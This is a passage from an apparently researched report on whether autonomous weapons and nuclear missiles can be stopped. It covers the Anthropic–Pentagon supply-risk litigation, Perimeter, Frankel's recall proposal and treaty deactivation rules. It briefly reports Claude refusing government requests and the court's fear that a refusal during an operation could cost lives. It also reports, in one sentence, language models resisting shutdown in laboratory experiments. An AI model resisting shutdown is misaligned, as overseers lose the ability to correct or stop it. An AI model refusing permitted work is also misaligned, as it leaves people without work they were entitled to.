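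A supplier could in principle hide a fault in a weapon's software, and tests might miss it if it appeared only in rare circumstances. Lin pointed out that many software suppliers could do this, and found no evidence that Anthropic would. A hidden fault would be a poor way to stop a weapon, because the supplier would have to guess before delivery when it would want the weapon to fail.

On 25 September the appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, without finding that Anthropic had bad motives. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), the majority held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude within the meaning of that law by training it to refuse certain tasks. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that such interference was a "certainty", not merely a risk.

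The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the evidence behind the ruling. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one government agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential military operation would violate its terms. The court's majority thought it reasonable to fear that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths.

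The US District Court for the Northern District of California had drawn weaker conclusions from similar evidence. It found that Claude had refused requests at the Centers for Disease Control because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic had helped fix the problem. It also found that an Anthropic executive had asked about Claude's use in one operation, but that the company did nothing to stop it and told the Pentagon it had no objection.

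The two rulings do not contradict each other about a remote switch, because the appeals court was concerned with how a supplier's training affects a model's reliability. At a hearing in May, Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A trained refusal gives the supplier real influence and works without a link, but the supplier cannot trigger it at a chosen moment or withdraw it if it proves to be a mistake.

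Supporters of the Pentagon also object to the contract terms themselves. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of an essential product. That is a sound reason for a military to choose another supplier, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to do so. But the argument does not show that a supplier could access a model already in use.

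A developer might be able to stop a weapon that relies on a model running on the developer's own servers. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can sometimes intervene in real time. A weapon that had to query such a model would depend on the model's developer much as the Russian drones depended on SpaceX.

The case was still open in late November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

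Refusing a task is different from resisting shutdown. Some language models have resisted shutdown in laboratory experiments, but those experiments did not test fielded weapons.

### Enemies

Jamming blocks the operator's abort command but does not let the enemy send one. The weapon then follows its lost-link behaviour, which may be to continue the attack. An enemy can also broadcast false satellite-navigation signals to send a weapon off course. Ukraine has done this to Russia's Shahed drones, some of which ended up in Belarus. They missed their targets, but a diverted drone can still carry a live warhead and hit someone else.

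Capturing a weapon gives an enemy more control than only stopping it, but is harder because the enemy has to forge the operator's commands or bring the weapon down intact. In December 2011 Iran displayed an American RQ-170 surveillance drone with little visible damage and claimed to have taken control of it electronically. American officials said it had malfunctioned, and public evidence has not settled which account is correct.

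Encryption makes commands harder to forge, but a captured weapon may contain the secret key it uses to verify them. If a whole fleet shares one key, an enemy who extracts it from a single wreck could order every drone in range to stop. Giving each drone its own key limits the loss to one drone, but the operator then has to send commands to each drone separately.

A weapon can be destroyed even if it receives no signals. Defenders can use guns, missiles, nets or interceptor drones, provided they see the weapon in time and have enough of these defences. The main obstacle is the number of attacking weapons, since a defence that destroys 90 per cent of 200 drones still lets 20 through.

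An enemy's ability to stop a weapon cannot replace the operator's, because the enemy wants to stop correct attacks as much as mistaken ones and has little reason to protect a third country's ship or the attacker's own troops.

### International bodies

There is no public evidence that any treaty body can recall or disable a state's weapons. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons operates through meetings and a small support staff, with no inspectors and no access to its members' weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect and seal nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can verify that a state has destroyed its stocks, but neither can send a command to a weapon. The UN Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but the governments at war have to order their forces to stop.

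A secret arrangement is conceivable, but states would have to give an outside body the means to stop weapons that they hide from their closest allies. The nearest precedent involved two allies. Between 1959 and 1963, Britain had American Thor nuclear missiles that could carry out a strike only if a British officer and an American officer each turned a key. Either government could prevent a strike, but neither could recall a missile after launch.

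### Machines that did not stop

On 16 August 1956 the US Navy launched an unmanned Hellcat, an old fighter converted into a practice target, from Point Mugu in California. It stopped responding to radio commands and headed towards Los Angeles. Two Air Force jets fired 208 rockets at it, and all of them missed. The rockets started fires that burned about 1,000 acres. The drone flew on until it ran out of fuel and crashed in the desert near Palmdale. People had noticed the fault and decided to act. The failure came at the third or fourth of the five steps needed to stop a weapon, because either the commands did not reach the drone or it could not carry them out.

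The Navy lost contact with a Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, during a test flight in Maryland on 2 August 2010. The third step had failed, because commands could no longer reach the aircraft. Its lost-link behaviour should then have returned it to base automatically, but a software fault prevented this, and it flew about 37 kilometres and entered restricted airspace near Washington. Operators restored the radio link and used it to bring the aircraft back.

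The third American runaway was JLENS, a 74-metre tethered airship carrying a radar to watch for cruise missiles. On 28 October 2015 it broke loose in Maryland and drifted about 250 kilometres to Pennsylvania, where its trailing cable cut power to thousands of homes. It had a device that should have deflated it automatically, but nobody had installed the batteries, and state police finally deflated it with shotguns. The fourth step failed because the device had no power, and the fifth failed because the balloon did damage before it came to rest.

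In a more recent case, on 5 October 2024, a Russian fighter shot down a Russian S-70 Okhotnik, a large experimental attack drone, over Ukrainian-held territory. Russia gave no public explanation. Many analysts inferred that the drone's operators had lost control and that the fighter's pilot destroyed it to keep it from the Ukrainians. If so, the third or fourth step failed, as in 1956, but this time the pilot hit the target. The wreckage still fell where Ukrainian forces could examine it.

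None of these machines is known to have attacked a wrong target, and the three American ones were unarmed. The sample is small, and it is unrepresentative because a runaway machine over an American suburb attracts far more attention than one over a battlefield, so these cases can show how attempts to stop a machine fail but not how often. In 1956, 2010 and 2015 the fault was obvious within minutes and nobody was jamming the controls, so the people in charge had better conditions than most operators would in a war.

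## Why a state may prefer a weapon it cannot recall

The people in charge of the runaway drones and airship all wanted to stop them, but a government may choose to build a weapon that nobody can stop. Enemies are more likely to believe a threat that the government cannot withdraw, and they cannot misuse a stop command if the weapon has none.

### Giving up the power to back down

Suppose a country threatens to use nuclear weapons if a rival invades its ally, and the rival could retaliate in kind. Carrying out the threat might destroy the country that made it, so the rival may not believe the threat.

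Thomas Schelling argued that a government can make such a threat credible by giving up its power to back down. His example was the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car wins, because only the other driver can now prevent a crash. This fails if the other driver does not see it or has just done the same.

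For example, suppose an invader gains 10 if the defender gives in and loses 100 if the defender retaliates. Invading is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below about 9 per cent (10/110). The invader will attack if it sees a 5 per cent chance that the defender's leaders will retaliate. It will not attack if it also sees a 20 per cent chance that a machine will retaliate without their approval. But if the leaders can recall the machine's missiles, and the invader expects them to do so 95 per cent of the time, the chance of retaliation falls back to 5 per cent.

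In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that an automated launch system commits a leader more firmly than a public threat or a high state of alert, because those still leave someone to decide whether to fire. They quote the political scientist Dan Reiter, who wrote that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

### The doomsday machine and Perimeter

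Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) shows an extreme case of this idea. The Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy life on the Earth's surface if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons or tries to switch the machine off. Strangelove, the American president's scientific adviser, explains that the machine is credible because nobody can interfere with it. But an American general sends bombers to attack without permission before the Soviet government has announced that the machine exists. The Americans recall the bombers, but one with a damaged radio flies on and attacks, which sets off the machine.

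A machine cannot deter anyone if it is kept secret. If the Soviets had announced theirs, American leaders would have had a strong reason to control their bombers more tightly, but an announcement could not have prevented a radio from breaking.

The real Soviet system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, does not fit Schelling's argument well, because the Soviet Union kept it secret too. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* cites Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet missile-forces colonel, as saying that Perimeter entered service in 1985 and became an open secret only in 1993. The American researcher Bruce Blair described it in the New York Times that year. According to Blair's *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons* (1993), American intelligence tracked a test of the system in November 1984, but the test seemed unremarkable.

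In Blair's account, Perimeter worked in four steps:

1. In a crisis, the general staff sent a radio station near Moscow part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
2. If the station's equipment then lost contact with the general staff and detected nuclear explosions nearby, it composed a launch order.
3. The order launched special rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads.
4. During a flight of about 30 minutes, these rockets signalled nuclear missiles across the Soviet Union to launch, without any action by local crews.

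Accounts differ on how much Perimeter relied on people. Blair wrote that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a system that passed launch authority to a junior official in a protected bunker, who could have refused, much as Stanislav Petrov dismissed a false alarm in 1983. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* notes that few details are public and likens Perimeter to an American system of radio rockets, which needed a human decision to launch.

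In all of these accounts, Perimeter was meant to guarantee retaliation after an attack had killed the Soviet leaders, not to stop living leaders from changing their minds. It may have given them a reason to wait, because leaders who knew that retaliation would follow their deaths had less need to launch on a doubtful warning. The retired Russian general Viktor Yesin, quoted by the blog Russian Defense Policy, said that Perimeter still works and that Russia has improved it, but that it could launch only the missiles that survived the enemy's first strike.

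### Experiments on automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more effective. Their British participants read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, President Vladimir Putin threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin kept control of whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. Both versions stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

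In the two public surveys, each person read one of these versions. The members of parliament read both, in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 members of parliament, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seemed more likely if NATO attacked | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No |
| Less support for attacking Russian forces | Yes | Not statistically significant | Yes, by 9 points |
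| Accidental nuclear use seemed more likely | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No |

The politicians put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions, yet were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that when a computer was in charge, the politicians were less sure of their estimate or thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. With 117 politicians, a difference of nine points comes to about ten people.

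Making the threat explicit raised its credibility among the politicians more than automating it did. An earlier version of the paper, Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025), also reports the politicians' answers to a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. They put the chance of nuclear use at 34 per cent after the vague warning, 38.5 per cent after the explicit threat under Putin's control and 39.1 per cent after the automated one.

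The experiments do not isolate the effect of making a threat irrevocable. The 2023 survey text stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence from the two later surveys because a real system might have an override. The effect on the public's willingness to attack was then no longer statistically significant, as one would expect if irrevocability mattered, but the politicians also read the version without that sentence and were still less willing to attack.

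Participants were also told that the system existed, so they did not have to judge whether it did. A real government would find it hard to prove to an enemy that it had such a system. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) note in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that the government would not hand over the source code and would have a strong incentive to claim falsely that it had automated its missiles. They argue, however, that the enemy does not need to be certain, since a 20 per cent chance was enough in the invasion example.

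### Leaders who want to keep their options open

The main objection to the commitment argument is that leaders rarely want to give up control. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that most leaders are unlikely to automate a nuclear launch, because the system could fail and because leaders dislike losing personal control over the decision. Leaders have even hesitated to make explicit nuclear threats because they feared limiting their later choices. The United States, China, Britain and France have all made some public commitment to keep nuclear weapons under human control, but Russia has not.

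Schwartz and Horowitz see the temptation as greatest for a government that fears an attack on its leadership, a rapid conventional defeat, or the loss of a war it is already fighting. Wargames run by the American political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider offer some support for this. In Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, she says that in many games, players who feared a total breakdown of command wanted to automate their nuclear launches completely. The games were short and stressful, and players seldom explained how their system would work, so the games are evidence of an impulse more than a policy.

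### Bombers and missiles

A government can recall a bomber after it takes off. During the Cold War, American bombers on alert could take off on a warning, fly towards the Soviet Union and turn round at a set point unless they received an order to continue. This let the government protect its bombers from an attack on their bases before it knew whether the warning was real.

The enemy could exploit this arrangement by blocking the order to continue, because a bomber crew that did not hear it would go home. A forged recall message might have had the same effect, although the crew could check its code.

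Long-range nuclear missiles have no crew and no recall command. Engineers could add one, since test missiles already carry explosives that a safety officer can set off by radio. The journalist Eric Schlosser, quoted in Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, wrote that Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, refused to put such explosives on operational missiles. It feared that the Soviets "might find a way to detonate them all in midflight".

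Schneider's research also suggests that an enemy who found such an opening would use it. Schwartz and Horowitz report that she and two colleagues gave some teams of officers, officials and academics a way to hack the other side's nuclear command system, and many did so.

### Frankel's proposal

In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990), the physicist Sherman Frankel argued that engineers could solve this problem. He pointed out that in 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union had each promised to make every effort to destroy or disarm a nuclear weapon launched by accident. Nearly two decades later, the United States still could not do this once a missile was in flight.

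Frankel proposed that satellites and radars should report every launch to a control centre. If nobody had authorised a launch, officials with the same authority as those who could order one would send a destruct code to the warhead by satellite. Disarming the warhead silently would be cheaper, but the target country could not see that it had been disarmed and might retaliate. He therefore considered a very small nuclear explosion in space, whose X-rays the target country could detect.

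Frankel expected critics to object that an enemy could guess or steal the code. A random code of 32 binary digits has about 4.3 billion possible values, so if the missile accepted only 100 attempts, an enemy would have about a 1 in 43 million chance of guessing correctly. Theft was a greater danger, and Frankel suggested changing the codes regularly and splitting them between several sites. His strongest safeguard was a second code that would permanently switch off the destruct mechanism once leaders had irrevocably decided to fight a nuclear war. The missiles could then be recalled in peacetime and in a crisis, but not in war.

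Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that the system would make their missiles more complicated and less reliable, though they somewhat preferred it to locks that would prevent them from firing without a code. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, told him that a president would want to hear that there was no risk at all.

A recall command might also make leaders more willing to launch. Frankel calculated that it would give them about 20 more minutes to check a warning after firing, which would make a threat to launch on warning more believable. He acknowledged that a president might use this to "play chicken", but thought the history of the previous 40 years made it unlikely. That history does not settle the question, because no president in those years had a missile that could be stopped. The other side would also see the missiles approaching and might fire before the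 launching state destroyed them.

In 2001 the former senator Sam Nunn revived the idea, proposing self-destruct devices for the missiles of the United States, Russia and other countries. Cole (2001) reports that Nunn thought they would protect against accidental launches more cheaply and effectively than missile defences.

### What a stop command is worth

A stop command is worth having if the harm it is expected to prevent is greater than the expected loss from an enemy exploiting it. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a mistaken launch that would do 1,000 units of harm, and the command works 90 per cent of the time. The command then prevents 9 units of expected harm (0.01 × 0.9 × 1,000). If an enemy has a 5 per cent chance of exploiting the command during a war, and this would do 100 units of harm to the weapon's owner, the expected loss is 5 units and the command is worth having.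 At 10 per cent, the expected loss is 10 units and the owner is better off without the command. The table adds three variations, all with invented numbers.

| Situation | Harm prevented | Expected loss | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance that an enemy exploits the command | 9 | 5 | +4 |
| 10% chance | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| 10% chance, but Frankel's second code blocks four-fifths of attempts | 9 | 2 | +7 |
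| 5% chance, but the owner ignores half the harm because it falls on foreigners | 4.5 | 5 | −0.5 |
| 5% chance, and recall makes an enemy attack costing 1,000 more likely by half a percentage point | 9 | 10 | −1 |

When the owner ignores harm to foreigners, it rejects a command that would make the world safer overall. In the last row, the security risk and the loss of commitment together outweigh the command's benefit, though neither would alone.

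### How drones differ from nuclear missiles

Schwartz and Horowitz stress that autonomous conventional weapons do far less damage per mistake than nuclear missiles. But armies use these conventional weapons in huge numbers, so mistakes are likely to happen more often. A drone that can circle for hours gives its owner more time to notice a fault than a missile that lands within 30 minutes. The owner may also be able to recall the drone and use it again, whereas the owner of a launched missile can only destroy it.

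The commitment argument is usually weaker for drones. A government can credibly threaten to shoot at invading tanks because doing so is in its interest, so it has less need to give up the option of backing down. However, players in RAND's 2020 wargame used greater autonomy to signal resolve. Schwartz and Horowitz also leave open whether their results apply to conventional threats.

The security problem is more immediate for drones than for nuclear missiles, because an enemy can attack drones' radio links every day and take captured drones apart. It has had no such practice against nuclear missiles in flight. But many drones already have a link for video and steering, so adding a stop command creates less new risk than fitting a receiver to a missile that has none.

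Much then depends on whether the drones share a code. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones, each with a 5 per cent chance of a mistaken attack that does harm of 10. A stop command that works 60 per cent of the time prevents an expected harm of 300 across the fleet. If each drone has its own code and an enemy stops 10 per cent of them, the army loses 100, counting each drone as a loss of 1. That is less than 300, so the army should keep the command. If all the drones share one code, the enemy needs to steal only that code to stop the whole fleet. Suppose the chance of theft is 10 per cent, and losing the fleet also means losing a battle worth 5,000. The expected loss is then 10 per cent of 6,000, or 600, which is more than 300, and the army would do better with drones that it cannot stop.

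## Rules that require weapons to be deactivated

An army deciding whether its weapons need a stop command may ignore the harm they could do to foreign ships and civilians. Since 1907, treaties have addressed part of that harm by requiring certain weapons to become harmless. Most of these rules take effect once a weapon has missed or is no longer useful, so its owner gives up little by obeying them. An owner gives up more by stopping a weapon that is still looking for a target, and governments have promised much less about doing so.

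### Drifting mines and spent torpedoes

In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid mines in the seas off China, a neutral country, and some broke loose and drifted. China's delegation told the Hague peace conference of 1907 that these mines had killed 500 to 600 Chinese civilians. The conference adopted a convention that forbids navies to:

- lay unanchored contact mines, unless the mines become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them
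- lay anchored contact mines that stay live after breaking loose
- use torpedoes that stay live after missing their target.

The one-hour rule comes close to regulating a weapon that has lost contact with its operator. If the rule applied to aircraft, a Harpy would have to become harmless an hour after launch, although it can search for up to nine hours.

Navies have found the torpedo rule easy to follow. According to the US Navy's handbook on the law of naval operations, all American torpedoes sink and become harmless at the end of their run. The navy gives up almost nothing by complying, since a live torpedo adrift would also endanger its own ships.

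The mine rules have a worse record. In both world wars, mines broke loose in large numbers and many were still live. The convention applied only if every country in the war had joined. Russia never did, so the convention did not formally bind either side in the First World War. It also set no deadline for navies without suitable mines, which only had to convert their stock "as soon as possible". In 2022 live mines drifted across the Black Sea, and Russia and Ukraine blamed each other. One of the mines damaged a Romanian minesweeper that September.

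### Land mines and cluster munitions

The CCW's amended protocol on land mines, adopted in 1996, sets numerical limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. No more than 10 per cent of the activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up, such as a battery that runs out, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. An unexploded mine with a dead battery therefore counts towards the first limit but not the second.

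Suppose an army scatters 10,000 such mines. Up to 1,000 may remain unexploded after 30 days, but if 1,000 do, the back-up must disable at least 990 of them by day 120. The second limit covers both mechanisms together, so any mine left active because a single fault disabled both counts toward it.

The limits apply to how a state designs and builds its mines, so a high failure rate in one minefield does not prove a breach. No inspectors check the designs, and mines have failed more often in war than their owners claimed. The protocol let states delay compliance for older mines by up to nine years, and China, Pakistan and Russia did so.

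Mines that soldiers lay by hand must meet the same limits unless the army fences, marks and monitors the area. Since 2022 Russia, a party to the protocol, has used hand-laid mines in Ukraine that have no self-destruct device, including the OZM-72. Clearance teams have found mines in unmarked fields, which suggests breaches. However, the protocol excuses an army that can no longer guard a minefield because the enemy has driven it out, so mines left behind in a retreat do not by themselves prove a breach.

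The protocol is less strict about scattered anti-vehicle mines. They need an effective self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism only "to the extent feasible", and their back-up should disable them when they no longer serve their military purpose. The protocol sets no number of days or failure rate for them.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans most weapons that scatter bomblets, but it exempts a weapon that meets five conditions:

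- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each can detect and attack a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism.
- Each also has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The M85 bomblet weighs about 300 grams and a shell carries dozens, so the convention bans it despite its self-destruct device. Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell qualifies for the exemption. It releases two submunitions that scan the ground for vehicles and fire at any they recognise. The convention thus allows a weapon that finds its own target, provided that it has two ways of disabling itself and one shot cannot release hundreds of them.

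States that joined the convention have largely complied. By the end of 2023 they had destroyed all their declared stocks, about 179 million submunitions, and campaigners monitoring the treaty had found no use by a member. But states that expected to need these weapons mostly stayed out. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States, also a non-member, has supplied some to Ukraine. Lithuania withdrew from the convention in March 2025.

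### American policy and the Political Declaration

Governments have no comparable treaty for autonomous weapons, but some have made promises about deactivating them. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI. One of them, "governable", includes the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The Pentagon repeated the idea in January 2023 when it reissued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. Weapons that use AI have to follow the 2020 principles, and the directive adds requirements for all autonomous weapons.

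The United States also put a version of the principle into the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in February 2023 and revised that November. More than 50 states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

| Text | Who must act | What must be possible | When | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
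| "Governable" principle, 2020 | The Pentagon, when it designs AI systems | Disengaging or deactivating deployed systems | After unintended behaviour; no deadline | As Pentagon policy |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | The Pentagon's designers and weapons programmes | Trained operators have clear procedures for deactivating system functions; the weapon ends its attack or asks for instructions if it cannot keep within the intended time and area | When the weapon reaches those limits; no deadline for an operator's command | As Pentagon policy |
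| Political Declaration, 2023 | Endorsing states | Responding to unintended behaviour, "for example" by deactivating systems | After unintended behaviour; no deadline | No |

The directive is the most demanding of the three because part of it works without an operator. A drone that cannot finish its attack within the intended area and time limit has to break off or request instructions, and if its link is down, it can only break off. The rule does not help if the commander set the area too wide, or if the drone attacks the wrong vehicle within the area and time limit.

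The other two texts depend on somebody noticing unintended behaviour. They also leave open what deactivating a "deployed" system means. An army that stops launching a faulty type of drone has arguably deactivated it, even if 20 of those drones are still in the air.

The Pentagon's policies bind its staff, but it can change them without approval from Congress or another government. If an American weapon hit a foreign ship, the ship's government could not enforce a Pentagon directive as a treaty.

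### The deactivation clause in Geneva

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems tried to draft a text that all 128 parties could accept. Its December 2025 draft says states should ensure that autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" a built-in device for self-neutralisation, self-deactivation or self-destruction. This is one of the draft's five measures for keeping the weapons under human judgement and control. The terms for these devices come from the mines protocol, but the draft leaves out the protocol's definitions and numerical requirements.

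The draft also borrowed from the cluster-munitions convention. Under it, states were not to make or acquire autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, but they could keep a few for training and developing countermeasures. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports one participant's objection that the draft had copied the convention's exception without its reporting duties. The chair deleted the whole paragraph on 3 September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" and that "should" might weaken states' existing obligations.

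The deactivation clause lasted longer. UNODA lists a further draft of 5 June and a draft final report of 7 July. In a statement on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch still counted the ability to "deactivate or neutralize" a weapon among the draft's elements and urged states to keep it.

Delegations then argued over the whole list of control measures, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Ukraine defended the list partly by arguing that it had parallels going back to 1907. China proposed a new deactivation clause: "When developing laws, appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities should be incorporated as needed." ("Laws" is the transcript's spelling of LAWS, lethal autonomous weapon systems.)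 China's delegate argued that weapons have different capabilities and that some small ones deactivate automatically when they lose their connection. His wording dropped "timely" and would have let each state decide whether a weapon needed a shutdown device.

The ICRC replied to such proposals that the list was already a minimum. It noted that the deactivation clause used the word "can", so users had to be able to deactivate a weapon but did not necessarily have to do so. Israel and Canada, however, regarded the measures as tools to choose from according to circumstances. Norway liked the chair's introduction to the list because it described the measures as neither mandatory nor optional. That wording may have helped the delegations agree, but a commander could not tell from it whether a particular weapon needs a shutdown device.

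The United States had long resisted fixed requirements for human control, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. The revised draft of 3 September also added the words "as feasible" to the paragraph before the list. According to another United Nations transcript, Sri Lanka objected that this could excuse the use of unmonitored weapons in intense fighting, where monitoring is hardest. Stop Killer Robots feared that the items on the list would become optional.

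Much of the list survived the final bargaining, but the public record does not show what happened to deactivation. According to the United Nations transcript, hours before the Group adopted its report, Turkey commented on paragraph 36D, which concerned changes to a weapon's mission parameters. In the December draft, that measure came directly before deactivation. Human Rights Watch later listed what states had cut from the final version, including ethical considerations, predictability and reliability, but did not mention deactivation.

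According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair told diplomats the following week that the report specified how people exercise control and the "relevant measures", but he did not name those measures. The clause may well have survived in some form. China's wording is less likely to have survived intact, because Human Rights Watch reports that states removed the references to design and development. No version of the clause would bind states, because the report itself is not binding.

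### A silent torpedo and a jammed drone

Suppose a submarine fires a torpedo without a guidance wire, then stays silent to avoid detection. The torpedo runs at 40 knots for 20 minutes, covering about 25 kilometres, and uses its own sonar to search for a warship. If it has not hit anything by the end of its run, it floods and sinks.

Nobody can deactivate this torpedo on command. It still meets the December wording, because "and/or" allows a built-in mechanism instead of a command, and flooding disables the torpedo at the end of its run. The same mechanism satisfies the 1907 rule on spent torpedoes. But neither rule protects a ferry that crosses the torpedo's path five minutes into the run. If the December wording required both a command and a mechanism, the navy would have to keep a wire attached or give up this kind of attack.

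Suppose a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour loses its link to its operator five seconds before it is due to hit a military truck. The drone is about 140 metres away, and a bus has just stopped beside the truck. The operator could have called off the attack at any time during the previous 20 minutes, but no longer can.

In the September talks, Finland's delegate opposed an Irish proposal that people must keep the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". She argued that every weapon has a point of no return. Singapore added that air defences may have only seconds to respond to an attack, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully.

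Norway supported a version of the Irish proposal, but denied that it required constant control. In Norway's view, people must be able to apply a judgement to the weapon at the moment the law requires that judgement. If the law requires the operator to call off the attack when the bus arrives, the drone fails this test, because the link was down during the seconds when the operator needed it, even though it worked for more than 99 per cent of the flight.

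Finland suggested that onboard software could abort the attack after people no longer can. A drone that can recognise the bus and turn away would be safer than one that cannot. However, it would rely on the same kind of software that chooses targets, and if that software mistakes the bus for a second truck, the drone will not turn away.

### How much "timely" and "and/or" allow

The December draft does not specify from what point "timely" deactivation is measured. It could be measured from when the weapon malfunctions, when somebody notices, or when the operator gives the order. If an operator takes four minutes to notice a fault and the weapon deactivates within ten seconds of the order, the army can report a delay of ten seconds, even though people near the weapon were in danger for more than four minutes.

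The Hague convention avoided this problem for drifting mines by requiring them to become harmless within one hour of a definite event, the loss of control. A single time limit would work poorly for all autonomous weapons, because one minute is quick for a Harpy that searches for hours but too slow for a drone five seconds from impact. States could instead agree to set a limit for each type of weapon before deploying it. The word "timely" does not oblige them to set any limit.

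The words "and/or" allow a state to rely on a command alone. An enemy with a jammer can then prevent deactivation, even though the weapon met the requirement when the army bought it. A state may also rely on a mechanism alone, which is easy because the borrowed term "self-deactivation" can simply mean that a battery runs out permanently. A small attack drone with a single-use battery might therefore comply without any change to its design, provided that its fuse also stops working when the battery is flat.

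A rule that required both a stop command and a timer would protect people better than a rule that required only one, though not at every moment. The cluster-munitions convention similarly requires its exempted weapons to have both a self-destruct mechanism and a self-deactivating feature. Suppose a stop command fails 40 per cent of the time under jamming, and a one-hour timer fails 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, a faulty drone with enough power to keep flying has a 4 per cent chance of still being active after an hour. Until the timer runs out, there is still a 40 per cent chance that nobody can stop it.

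## When states agree to limit weapons

An army that fits its drones with both a timer and a stop command gives up some advantage in battle, so its government will hesitate to do this unless its rivals do the same. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin explained that even governments that expect to fight each other might agree to such limits, because they share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants. They wrote that arms control should aim to make war less likely, less destructive if it happens, and cheaper to prepare for.

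The aims of arms control can conflict. Missiles on submarines cost more than missiles in silos but are harder to destroy in a surprise attack. An agreement that encouraged both sides to buy submarines could therefore make war less likely but preparing for it more expensive. For Schelling and Halperin, arms control did not have to mean fewer weapons, and it included informal understandings under which each side holds back as long as the other does.

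### When inspection is too dangerous

If two rivals spend heavily on weapons and end up no safer, both would gain from a deal to spend less. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspection is the main obstacle. A state will not give up a weapon unless it can check that its rival has too. But inspections thorough enough to detect cheating may also show the rival where a state's forces are and how to attack them.

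Suppose two rivals would each save 10 by agreeing not to build a weapon. Either would gain 30 by building it secretly, but lose 40 if caught. Cheating is worthwhile on average unless the chance of being caught is above 43 per cent (30/70). If inspections good enough to deter cheating also expose each side to attack, and each loses 15 as a result, that loss exceeds the 10 saved and both are better off without a deal. If each loses only 4, they can agree.

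Iraq in the 1990s is one of Coe and Vaynman's cases. Saddam Hussein's government had destroyed most of its banned weapons by the end of 1991, yet it kept obstructing the United Nations inspectors who could have confirmed this. Coe and Vaynman argue that the government feared the inspections would help the United States attack it. This fear had some basis, since American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces, and many of the targets that the United States and Britain bombed in December 1998 belonged to the organisations that protected Saddam.

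Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that reveal only what the other side needs to know. Under New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, American and Russian inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' design. This method works when a count is enough to show whether a state is complying.

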